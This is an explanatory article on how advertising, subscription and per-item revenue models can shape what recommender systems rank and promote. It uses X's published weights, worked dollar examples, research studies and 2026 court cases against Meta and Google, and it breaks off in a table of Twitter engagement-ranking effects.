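# How advertising, subscriptions and per-item payments shape what recommendation systems promote

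## How can the way a platform earns money become its recommender's goal?

A recommender system selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. Recommenders fill the feeds of Instagram, X and TikTok, the home screens of Netflix and YouTube, and the rows of suggested goods on Amazon. Human editors could not do this work, because the catalogues run to millions or billions of items and every user gets a different list. Engineers instead give the system an objective, which is a quantity to increase, and machine-learning models estimate which items will increase it for each user. On most large social platforms, this objective is mainly predicted engagement, which includes clicks, replies, shares, time spent and other activity the platform can record.

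The companies that choose these objectives also have to make money. Through ordinary ranking and testing, their revenue can come to shape what a recommender promotes, even when revenue appears nowhere in its code.

### How a recommender builds a list

Instagram's Explore page, where users look for things from accounts they do not follow, chooses from billions of possible items, according to Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023). Running the most accurate model on all of them whenever someone opens the app would take far too much computation, so Explore narrows them in stages. A retrieval stage selects candidates, an early ranking stage reduces their number, a late ranking stage orders the rest with models that need more computation, and a last step rearranges the result. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public page updated in June 2026, gives much the same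 outline. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) lists other places besides the main feed where this happens, including the choice of which comments surface and which notifications count as important.

X, formerly Twitter, can be examined more closely because it publishes ranking code. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reported a release of the code behind its "For You" feed on 14 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reader's walkthrough of that code, follows one request from start to finish. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some that a model retrieves from elsewhere. Fifty survive scoring and 35 reach the screen. The system keeps the extra posts because safety checks after the ranking will remove a few.

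The scoring step matters most here. For each candidate, X's model makes about sixty separate predictions: how likely this user is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and also how many seconds the user will spend on it. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a prediction about this user and this post, which the model learns to make from data. Each w is a weight that X has chosen to set how much each action counts.

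Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the early December 2026 release, gives these weights among others:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Bookmark | 0 |
| Mark "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

In an invented example that counts only likes, link copies and "not interested" marks, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 0.2% chance of copying its link and a 0.1% chance of marking it "not interested". Its score is 0.0708 + 0.04 − 0.0557, or about 0.055. Post B has only a 4% chance of a like but a 1% chance of a link copy, with the same 0.1% chance of being marked "not interested". It scores about 0.173 and ranks above A. If B's chance of being marked "not interested" rose to 0.5%, its score would fall to about −0.05,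 below A's.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the scoring formula uses only the predicted chance that the viewer will take each action, not counts of past likes or reports. An earlier version weighted a like at 0.5 and a report at −234, and some people wrongly claimed this meant one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large to affect a score at all.

X then adjusts the sum. For instance, it scales down the scores of repeated posts by one author and cuts the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a quarter. The weights also change over time. According to Mick, the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted, when discussing the company's earlier release of ranking code, that platforms often adjust such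 weights and that Twitter had already updated the file once.

### Who decides what the weights should be

Engineers mostly settle such questions with A/B tests. They give a changed version of the system to randomly chosen users, keep the old one for everyone else, and compare the two groups on metrics chosen in advance. If the results look good, they release the change to everyone. Meta describes "constant experimentation" at every layer of its funnel, which includes adjusting the weights.

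*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. It distinguishes four senses in which a platform can "maximise" something. At the top level, a company has topline goals, such as daily active users or revenue. A team has goals for six to twelve months, which it checks against a holdout group of users who did not get its new features. A single change has launch metrics, usually measured over one or two weeks. At the lowest level are the predictions inside the ranking score. Revenue is a common topline goal, but people working at the lower levels don't need to see it.

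Many platforms would like to know which weights best keep users coming back over months, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find out. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can test only a small share of the possible combinations. Data from ordinary use mixes up the effect of the weights with differences between users. Some firms automate the search. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in use at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, that treats the weights as actions and learns which ones raise a "North Star" metric such as retention or growth. Choosing the metric in such a system therefore indirectly determines the weights.

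### Money in and money out

A revenue model is the way money comes in, and three matter here. Under advertising, businesses pay the platform to show their messages to its users, so more attention generally means more advertisements to sell. Under subscription, users pay a regular fee, and income depends on how many join and how long they stay; an extra hour of viewing brings no extra fee. Under a per-item model, the platform earns a margin or commission on each purchase, rental or booking, and some items earn it more than others. (The next section turns these into formulas.)

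Few large firms earn money in only one way. YouTube sells advertising and also a subscription that removes it, Spotify has a free tier with advertisements and a paid one, and Amazon earns from sales, Prime memberships and sellers who pay for prominence. Advertising became the web's main business model even though there were alternatives. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman describe Tripod, an early web-hosting company and forerunner of social networks, where Zuckerman worked. Over five years it tried dozens of models, including subscriptions, branded merchandise and a cut when readers of its investment advice bought mutual funds, but advertising was the one that attracted funding. They argue that advertising pushes a platform to collect data about users, hold their attention, and favour advertisers over users when their interests conflict.

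A platform's payout rule, the formula by which it pays artists, authors or other creators, is separate from its revenue model. Two music services could charge listeners the same monthly fee, but one could divide the combined fees by each artist's share of total streams, while the other divides each listener's fee among the artists that listener played. Artists' incomes would differ even though the services had the same revenue model. Many platforms pay nothing to most of the people who supply their content, which is also a kind of payout rule.

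### Four places where money can enter

Some commercial influence is visible in a platform's code. After X's ranker has finished, for example, the default advertising module sorts posts by whether they are safe for brands and rearranges them so that advertisements appear only next to compatible ones. Revenue can also shape what a recommender promotes through four routes that are harder to see, without anyone writing "maximise revenue" into the code. From here on, "hidden" refers to influence through any of these four routes.

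**The choice of proxy and weights.** A proxy is a quantity that engineers can measure quickly and use in place of the platform's final goal. An advertising business has an obvious reason to favor proxies that track attention, because people who see more posts can be shown more advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues note that when Facebook and Instagram moved some users to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, since the formulas behind the normal feeds also contained many other terms. Cunningham and colleagues also report strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, which a subscription business needs at least as much as an advertising business does, so an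 engagement formula alone doesn't reveal which revenue model produced it.

When a company ships only changes that improve a chosen metric, the length of the test can matter as much as the metric. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms. The largest effect came from switching off its penalties for clickbait and for pages built to carry advertisements. These users were seeing about 0.4% more posts after one month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and passed that of the comparison group by three months. A company that judged both changes on activity in the first few weeks would have chosen wrongly both times, even for its own commercial interests. Pressure for quick growth in advertising impressions, trial sign-ups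 or orders may lead a company to judge changes that early.

**A limit on lost revenue** can make earning money part of the recommender's goal. Engineers often set guardrails, which are metrics that a change may not harm beyond a set amount, and revenue can be one of them. Suppose a new set of weights raises users' ratings of their feed by 1% but costs 0.3% of revenue, and the company tolerates a loss of only 0.1%. The company rejects that change, but it releases another that leaves ratings where they were and adds 0.3% to revenue. Over several hundred such tests, the recommender drifts towards whatever earns more, even though each engineer was trying to improve something else. Published ranking code, such as X's, doesn't reveal this process because it contains the weights that survived but not the tests that other weights failed.

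A platform's payout rule can change what its recommender promotes, because a recommender can promote only what someone has made. If a video site starts paying creators by the minute watched, some of them will make longer videos. Longer videos will then make up more of the pool of candidates and appear more often in people's feeds, even if the ranking team changes none of the recommender's weights.

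### Why a proxy drifts from its target

Watch time is a reasonable proxy for how much people value a video, as long as the videos weren't selected for their watch time. But a recommender searches an enormous pool for the videos with the highest predicted watch time. People value some of these highly, while others hold attention for different reasons, such as a payoff that the creator keeps postponing. The more strongly the system selects for watch time, the more it recommends videos whose watch time overstates their value. Creators then notice what does well and make more of it, which further weakens the correlation between watch time and value. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the context of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control.

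In a recent case, X's August code gave a reply ten times the weight of a like. A reply takes effort, which makes it look like a good sign of interest, but people also reply when they are angry. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared each user's feed of followed accounts with the feed the algorithm chose. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that fitted them. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces a post in which Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, called the reply predictor "the largest contributor" to users seeing ragebait. Bier wrote that X had since given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts. The code makes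 the reply term only four times as large, by adding 15 to a base weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other.

Stated values are also an imperfect measure. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) had users rank their feeds by values they had picked, and found that the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement feed's. But Epstein concedes that feeds ordered this way could echo people's own tastes. Both studies show that engagement differs from what users say they care about, but neither measured revenue, so they cannot show that advertising caused the difference.

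### An early warning from Google's founders

The suspicion that a platform's way of earning money might shape its results is older than social media. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which presented Google as a research prototype at Stanford, Brin and Page (1998) wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When they searched for "cellular phone", one of the prototype's top results was a study of how phone use distracts drivers, which ranked highly because of citations from other pages. They thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble defending that result to its advertisers.

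Brin and Page had several kinds of bias in mind. OpenText, a rival search engine, had reportedly sold companies the top position for particular queries. The practice caused an uproar, and OpenText did not last as a search engine. Brin and Page worried more about subtler bias that the market would tolerate, such as ranking "friendly" companies slightly higher and competitors slightly lower, which outsiders would struggle to detect. They also described a major search engine that failed to return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that query, and fixing the search might have cost the engine the sale. They added that consumers need fewer advertisements when a search engine is better, so improving the engine reduces the income that pays for it. They acknowledged, however, that some advertisers would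 always pay to win customers from a rival or announce something new.

The airline case is weak evidence, because Brin and Page observed only one missing homepage and one advertisement, and could not know whether anyone had left the fault in place on purpose. But it illustrates how a revenue goal could be hidden, since a company would only have to leave a fault unrepaired when fixing it would cost money. The fault was noticed only because people who search for an airline by name know which page should appear. Someone scrolling a feed hasn't searched for anything, so they don't expect a particular page and wouldn't notice if it were missing.

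## How would each revenue model rank the same items?

One way to compare revenue models is to assign a dollar value to showing each item under each model, then rank the items by that value. Real rankers, such as X's weighted sum, seldom work in dollars, but a dollar ranking shows which items a platform would favour if its proxies and tests tracked its income exactly. This gives a baseline for judging what real recommenders promote.

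### What one showing is worth

An advertising platform earns money while people watch, so the value of showing an item is:

value = hours watched × ad revenue per hour

The hours are an average over everyone who sees the item, including people who scroll past it. Revenue per hour varies widely, depending on ad load and what advertisers will pay. EMARKETER's *Are advertisers overindexing on Meta?*, an undated forecast from a market research firm, gives figures of $0.93 per person per hour for Facebook and Instagram, $0.16 for TikTok and $0.13 for YouTube. If a platform passes a fixed percentage of this money to creators, every item's value falls by the same percentage, so the order stays the same.

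Because a subscriber's fee doesn't depend on viewing, an item affects income only by making the subscriber more or less likely to stay, and by what it costs to show:

value = change in the chance of renewal × value of a renewal − royalty

The value of a renewal is the profit the platform expects from a subscriber who stays, over a chosen number of months. The formula includes the royalty only where the platform pays by use. Iyengar, Ma and Sethuraman (2026), in *Assortment and Procurement Design in Dual-Mode Content Platforms*, model a service that can either rent content, paying for each play, or buy titles and reuse them across its whole audience. In their model, a larger audience makes more of the catalogue worth buying.

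Under a per-item model the platform earns when somebody buys:

value = chance of purchase × margin

The margin is the price minus the platform's cost, or the commission if someone else sells the item. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023), a review of 135 papers, traces this product to some of the earliest work on profit-aware recommendation. Later versions drop any item in which the user's predicted interest is too low, however high its margin.

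The subscription formula counts a change in probability, while the per-item formula counts the whole probability of a purchase, including purchases that would have happened anyway. The marketing scholar Anand Bodapati objected to counting those purchases. He argued, as Jannach and Adomavicius (2017) report in *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems*, that a shop with few slots should consider what the customer would do without the recommendation, and may do better to leave out an item the customer is likely to buy regardless.

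### How researchers classify revenue models

Jannach and Adomavicius base their classification on an earlier study of recommender businesses. The classification has one category for extra sales, a second for fees from additional transactions and subscriptions, and a third for other fees, such as those from advertising, sponsorship, user referrals and licences for software or content. Grouping subscriptions with transactions makes sense in accounting, since the user pays in both cases, but the two are quite different for a ranking system. The platform can trace the revenue from a purchase to a specific item, but it has to estimate how much each item contributed to a monthly fee.

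De Biasio and colleagues divide companies by the same revenue models and match each model to the measure a company is likely to pursue. A retailer such as Walmart would try to shift purchases towards profitable items. A service funded by advertising, such as YouTube, would want more clicks, because clicks lead to viewing and viewers see advertisements. A subscription service such as Netflix would pursue engagement, because engagement correlates with retention. In their scheme, advertising and subscription businesses have rather similar targets, even though their formulas are very different.

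*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) summarises a scheme by Jannach and Zanker that sorts value by how it arises instead of by who pays. One category, "lock-in and churn prevention", corresponds to the renewal term above. Another is complementarity, such as suggesting a band's merchandise alongside its songs. None of the three formulas can represent complementarity, because each values one item on its own.

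Most of the methods that Jannach and Adomavicius reviewed focus on the short term and measure success mainly by improved sales. They found only a few studies that used customer lifetime value, the total a business expects to earn from a customer.

### Four items in three orders

The following example uses invented numbers throughout. A platform has four items it could show a user:

| Item | Minutes watched | Change in chance of renewal (percentage points) | Royalty | Chance of purchase × margin |
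|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stream of short clips | 60 | +0.05 | $0.02 | $0.001 |
| B: licensed drama | 45 | +0.5 | $0.10 | $0.036 |
| C: in-house show | 40 | +0.4 | none | $0.010 |
| D: film about a product | 15 | +0.2 | $0.05 | $0.180 |

The product film gets its $0.18 from, say, a 0.6% chance that the viewer buys a camera on which the platform makes $30. The drama's $0.036 might be a 1.2% chance of selling the box set at a margin of $3. Suppose also that advertising brings in $0.20 an hour and that a renewal is worth $60. The drama is then worth 0.75 × $0.20 = $0.15 to an advertising platform. To a subscription platform it is worth 0.005 × $60 = $0.30, less the $0.10 royalty, which leaves $0.20. The same arithmetic for all four gives:

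| Item | Advertising | Subscription | Subscription, no royalties | Per-item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clips | $0.200 | $0.010 | $0.030 | $0.001 |
| B: drama | $0.150 | $0.200 | $0.300 | $0.036 |
| C: in-house show | $0.133 | $0.240 | $0.240 | $0.010 |
| D: product film | $0.050 | $0.070 | $0.120 | $0.180 |
| **Order** | A B C D | C B D A | B C D A | D B C A |

The clips rank first under advertising and last under both subscriptions and per-item payments. People watch them for an hour, but this barely affects whether they stay subscribed and leads to almost no purchases. People watch the product film for only a quarter of an hour, but it ranks first under per-item payments by a wide margin.

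No two of these items keep the same order under all three models. Without royalties, the drama would rank above the in-house show under all three, because viewers watch it longer, it leads to more renewals and it sells better. The subscription platform ranks the drama lower because it owes royalties when the drama is played but not when the in-house show is. Economists have modelled this incentive to favour cheaper content.

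A service can also combine two of these models. On a paid plan with advertisements, the platform would add the advertising and subscription values and rank the items C B A D. The clips rise one place because the hour spent watching them now earns advertising revenue. The weight given to hours should depend on the service. EMARKETER's *Social media's audience share continues to be at odds with how marketers...* forecasts that in 2026 social media will take 32% of US advertising spending on 13% of people's media time, while subscription streaming takes 3% on 16%. By those figures, an hour on social media attracts about thirteen times as much advertising spending as an hour of subscription streaming, so a streaming service with an advertising tier probably still has more to gain from renewals than from longer sessions.

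The example changes only the objective and holds the items fixed. Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025), in *Clicks Versus Conversion*, did much the same with real shoppers at Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer. Product pages showed a panel of up to sixteen similar items, with candidates chosen by the same method for every customer. Different groups of customers then saw the candidates ranked by models trained to predict clicks, additions to the basket or completed orders, while another group got no ranking model. Over twelve days, the model trained on orders raised the value of goods sold by more than five times as much as the model trained on clicks, though it slightly reduced clicks. The click model didn't significantly increase even clicks, apparently because the method for choosing candidates already captured what people click on. The test was short, covered one company and measured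 sales value, not margin. Still, the revenue model was the same for every group, so a business can get quite different results depending on which step towards a sale it trains its ranker to predict.

### How far ahead the platform looks

The advertising order A B C D depends on counting only the money from this sitting. A user who gives up on the service will see no advertisements next month, and advertising platforms do track whether people return. Suppose the platform counts $40 of future advertising revenue for each user it keeps, and that the four items affect the chance of keeping a user exactly as they affect renewals in the table. Each item's value is now today's advertising revenue plus its effect on retention times $40:

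| Item | Today's ad revenue | Future ad revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: drama | $0.150 | $0.200 | $0.350 |
| C: in-house show | $0.133 | $0.160 | $0.293 |
| A: clips | $0.200 | $0.020 | $0.220 |
| D: product film | $0.050 | $0.080 | $0.130 |

The clips drop from first place to third, although the same advertisers are paying the same rates.

At $0.20 an hour, $40 equals 200 hours of future viewing. If future hours earn as much as present ones, the rate cancels out and only the number of hours affects the order. The clips rank first as long as the platform counts fewer than about 56 future hours per retained user, or roughly eight weeks for someone who watches an hour a day. Above that, the drama does. The in-house show also overtakes the clips past about 95 hours, and the product film overtakes them past 500. The order is then B, C, D, A, the same as for a subscription service that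 pays no royalties.

A subscription platform can be short-sighted too. If it counts only next month's fee of, say, $15, the order becomes C, A, D, B, and the in-house show is the only item whose effect on renewals covers its cost. The drama, which was a close second when a renewal was worth $60, is now last. If the platform values a renewal at more than $100, the drama overtakes the in-house show, even though the drama carries a royalty.

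The time horizon can matter as much as the revenue model. Extending the advertising platform's horizon past 500 hours reverses the order of three of the six pairs of items, and the subscription and per-item rankings also differ on three pairs. Someone who saw only the advertising platform's final list could easily mistake it for a subscription business's list.

Companies build scores that combine immediate income with value to the user. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes Pinterest's ad ranker, which multiplies the advertiser's bid by the chance of the action the advertiser wants, then adds a weighted sum of the chances of other kinds of engagement. An ad gets a score of zero if its expected revenue is below a set minimum. The weights play the same role as the $40 above by setting how much immediate revenue Pinterest will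 give up for a better user experience, but the extra terms predict engagement, not whether users come back.

In per-item businesses, the time horizon matters mainly because of trust, which none of the formulas includes. Jannach and Adomavicius simulated a single round of recommendations, using real film ratings and randomly assigned profits that averaged $2 per film. They ranked films above a minimum predicted rating by profit. When every simulated user bought one film from a list of ten, lowering the minimum to about 4.5 stars out of five raised average profit from about $2 to about $3 with very little loss of accuracy. When they made users less likely to buy films with lower predicted ratings, profit peaked at a minimum of about 4.5 stars and declined at lower minimums. Every setting they plotted that ranked by profit still earned more than the $1.30 from recommending the highest-rated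 films alone.

A single round can't show how disappointment affects customers' later purchases. Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022) simulated 610 customers and 9,742 films over 1,000 rounds in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*. Customers were satisfied if a film they bought was in the top quarter of those still available to them, judged by their own tastes. Good and bad experiences added up to a level of trust, which set the chance of buying again. A provider that recommended only its most profitable films earned more at first, but it lost its customers' trust and finished with about 26% less total profit than one that considered only their tastes. In versions where customers also influenced each other through social media, the shortfall was between 8% and 17%.

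Mixing the two aims worked best. Giving taste 90% of the weight and profit 10% earned about 20% more than ranking by taste alone, and so did an even split. But customers under the even split were buying much less often by the end, so it would probably have fallen behind in a longer run. The exact percentages mean little, because the profits were synthetic and the purely profit-seeking provider ignored taste, which few real shops would do. The more useful finding is that anyone who stopped the test early would have chosen the profit-only strategy, which later did worse than ranking by taste alone.

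### When all three models agree

All three models rank one item above another if people watch it longer, it adds more renewal revenue after royalties, and it is expected to bring in more margin. A popular series that the platform owns and whose box set sells well could rank first under all three.

The revenue models would probably produce similar rankings for most of a catalogue. An item that a user never opens brings in no advertising revenue, sells nothing and does little for renewals, so every model gives a platform reason to discard the vast majority of candidates. The rankings differ mostly among the remaining items, all of which the user might plausibly enjoy.

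They can also agree if a subscription platform can't measure an item's effect on renewals and ranks by minutes watched instead. Its order is then A B C D, the same as the short-sighted advertising platform's.

### What the formulas leave out

That shortcut is tempting because a platform can log minutes watched within the hour, while a single programme's effect on renewals is tiny and takes weeks to appear. Suppose 95% of subscribers renew each month. By a standard rule of thumb for experiments, detecting the drama's half-point effect would take about 30,000 users in each group. Detecting the tenth-of-a-point difference between the drama and the in-house show would take about 760,000 in each. An error of only 0.07 points in the drama's estimated effect would swap the two in the subscription ranking. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, takes the usual approach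 to this problem. It estimates how much extra viewing the recommender generates and cites earlier research linking engagement and diversity of viewing to retention, so the step from viewing to renewals is inferred from correlation.

The formulas also score each item as though it appeared alone, while users see a list. This matters for subscriptions. In the model by Iyengar and colleagues, users compare the advertising version, the paid version and leaving, and they subscribe once the expected value of the content reaches the fee. Any value beyond that point adds cost but no revenue. In a synthetic test with ten families of content, the platform therefore tended to show subscribers a smaller selection, just good enough to justify the fee, and users of the advertising version a larger one to generate more clicks. Real subscribers are less exact about when they cancel, but a good recommendation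 is still worth less to the platform when the user was going to renew anyway. For advertising, *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) scores a whole page by adding advertising value and engagement and subtracting a penalty for exposure to advertisements. It also caps the number of advertisements and sets a minimum distance between them.

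**Competition** changes the values of the ranker's inputs. If users can easily switch to a rival app, a dull evening hurts retention more than it would if they had no alternative. De Biasio and colleagues warn that in shops with many sellers, rewarding high-margin items could push sellers to raise their prices, which would change both the margins and the chances of purchase that the ranker originally used.

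**Creators' responses** change the items themselves. *Content-hosting platforms* (Casner and Teh, 2022) models creators who choose between broad content, which many people like a little, and niche content, which a few people will pay a lot for. Recommendations and advertising revenue push creators towards broad content because both reward having more viewers, while paid memberships push them towards niche content. In this model, a platform with no rivals always gains by adding memberships to its advertising business, because it can set its commission high enough to make up for the viewers it loses as content becomes more specialised. If a rival also sells memberships, competition holds the commission down, and adding memberships can lose money.

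Platforms can also use recommendations to reward creators. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that motivates creators either with money or with exposure, which it provides by showing viewers something other than what they would like best. When each hour of attention earns a lot of advertising revenue, rewarding creators with exposure costs the platform more, so it pays them in cash and recommends more accurately. Rules that make advertising less profitable could therefore make recommendations worse. The formulas here don't capture this effect because they assume the four items exist whatever the platform does.

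Advertising can also affect how much a platform spends on content. In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026) consider a service that sells access and shows advertisements. As advertising becomes more profitable, the service opens more of its catalogue to people who pay little or nothing. The better that content is, the less reason anyone has to choose the expensive plan, so the service gains less from improving quality and invests less in it. Choi and Jeon had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that services combining the two kinds of revenue are biased towards consumers. Ichihashi and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier model's assumption that all consumers are alike, which means it has no cheap plan that could draw customers away from an expensive one.

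## What do recommenders promote when advertisers pay?

Under the advertising formula in the last section, an item is worth more the longer people watch it. Meta, which earns almost all its money from advertising, for years set goals for how much time users spent, and lawyers showed juries several of these goals in 2026.

### What Meta aimed for

The first of these trials, in Los Angeles, was a test case to help the parties predict the outcomes of many similar claims. A 20-year-old woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., argued that the designs of Instagram and Google's YouTube had made her a compulsive user as a child and harmed her mental health. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors a 2015 email in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave his goal for 2016 as a 12% increase in the time users spent, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social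 media harm accusations* (2026). Zuckerberg replied that Meta no longer has "time spent" goals.

Lanier also had later documents, including "milestones" from 2022 in which Instagram staff projected that average daily use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026, a little under 5% a year. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle report in *Takeaways* that Zuckerberg said milestones are not goals: "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see." They also describe a document in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that its short-video feature, Reels, had "driven time to all-time highs". Mosseri's personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent.

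Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury only that Meta had dropped time goals for its teams "at some point". In a deposition recorded in 2025 for a separate case in New Mexico, he said that time spent had been one of the major engagement goals and that Meta had focused on other metrics since "sometime during 2017 and beyond" (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). Instagram launched Reels in 2020, so Mosseri's stretch goal came after the change. Both accounts could be true if executives kept watching time spent and hoping it would grow, without making it any team's formal target. But the reported testimony doesn't cover which metrics decide whether a change launches or how much predicted viewing counts in the ranking score, and dropping a team goal doesn't settle either question.

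Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, arguing that people will do something more if it is valuable. Lanier asked whether doing something more could also be a sign of addiction. Zuckerberg said that it could, but that he didn't think this applied to Instagram. According to Duffy and colleagues, he also described time as a proxy for Instagram's success against its competitors. That differs from value to users, because an hour spent on Instagram instead of TikTok counts just as much towards beating TikTok if the user regrets it.

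Zuckerberg disputed the idea that Meta makes more money by getting people to spend as much time as possible on its platforms, and said he didn't care about "the next quarter or so". The worked example in the last section gives his view some support, because the advertising platform stopped putting the most time-consuming item first when it took enough future viewing into account.

A long time horizon can discourage a company from giving adults a tiresome feed, but evidence from a second trial suggests it can also make a child's habit more valuable to the company. On 18 August 2026, four states leading a coalition of 29 opened a case against Meta in federal court in Oakland, California. Their exhibits included a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Another was an internal study of children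 aged roughly 10 to 12, titled "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones". Yet Zuckerberg said teenagers bring in less than 1% of revenue, because most have little to spend and advertisers don't value them. A company interested only in this quarter's advertising revenue would be unlikely to make teenagers' time its main goal, but a company counting on decades of use might.

### How the trials ended

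On 25 March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, half in compensation and half in punitive damages. Meta has to pay 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by mid-July both companies were appealing (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

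The Oakland case ended on 26 August, in its second week, when Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, notes that Meta has denied the allegations. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*), so no court decided whether the states had proved their case.

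The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6am, and an option to have a feed that is not personalised. EPIC, an American privacy group, adds that teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay, and that about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions and making payments of their own. If a teenager is going to reach the two-hour limit whatever Instagram shows, a more absorbing video earns Meta nothing extra that day. Meta still earns as much as before from each hour that other users spend. In CDD (2026), the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, objects that the settlement does not change the business model that produced the harm.

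The trials provide stronger evidence about what executives wanted than about how advertising affected ranking. K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on product design, including infinite scroll and the like button, partly because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A jury can find a design negligent without deciding whether advertising revenue motivated it or changed the order of anyone's feed.

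### YouTube's three objectives

YouTube has changed its recommender's objective more than once while advertising remained its main source of income. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering there, describes the changes in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Early recommendations relied on clicks, which favoured misleading titles and thumbnails because a click counted even if the viewer gave up after ten seconds. In 2012 YouTube began ranking by watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%.

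That was a commercial risk, since many of YouTube's advertisements play before a video begins, and fewer views meant fewer chances to show them. But the switch improved the recommendations in one respect and also gave the company a better commercial proxy, because watch time is much closer than clicks to what an advertising business can sell over a longer period. YouTube later set a target of one billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016, as Goodrow recounts in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018).

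Watch time had its own faults, and YouTube later added surveys. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watch time" only if they give it four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model on the responses to predict how everyone else would have rated the video. In a hypothetical example, a user would watch video A for 10 minutes with a 40% chance of rating it highly, and video B for 6 minutes with an 80% chance. Video B has the higher expected valued watch time (6 × 0.8 = 4.8 minutes, compared with 10 × 0.4 = 4 minutes for A), even though the user would watch A for longer.

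An advertising platform can therefore rank by clicks, by time or by time that people say was well spent, and YouTube has used all three. Goodrow doesn't give the weight of the survey prediction in the final score, so it's hard to know how often that prediction outweighs plain watch time when the two conflict. The history also doesn't include a case where YouTube knowingly accepted a permanent loss of revenue for better ratings, and its demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time only briefly.

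### What engagement ranking promotes

The clearest evidence on what an engagement formula ranks highest comes from Twitter (now X). In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, hiding them from view as it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

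The table gives the difference between ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
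| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

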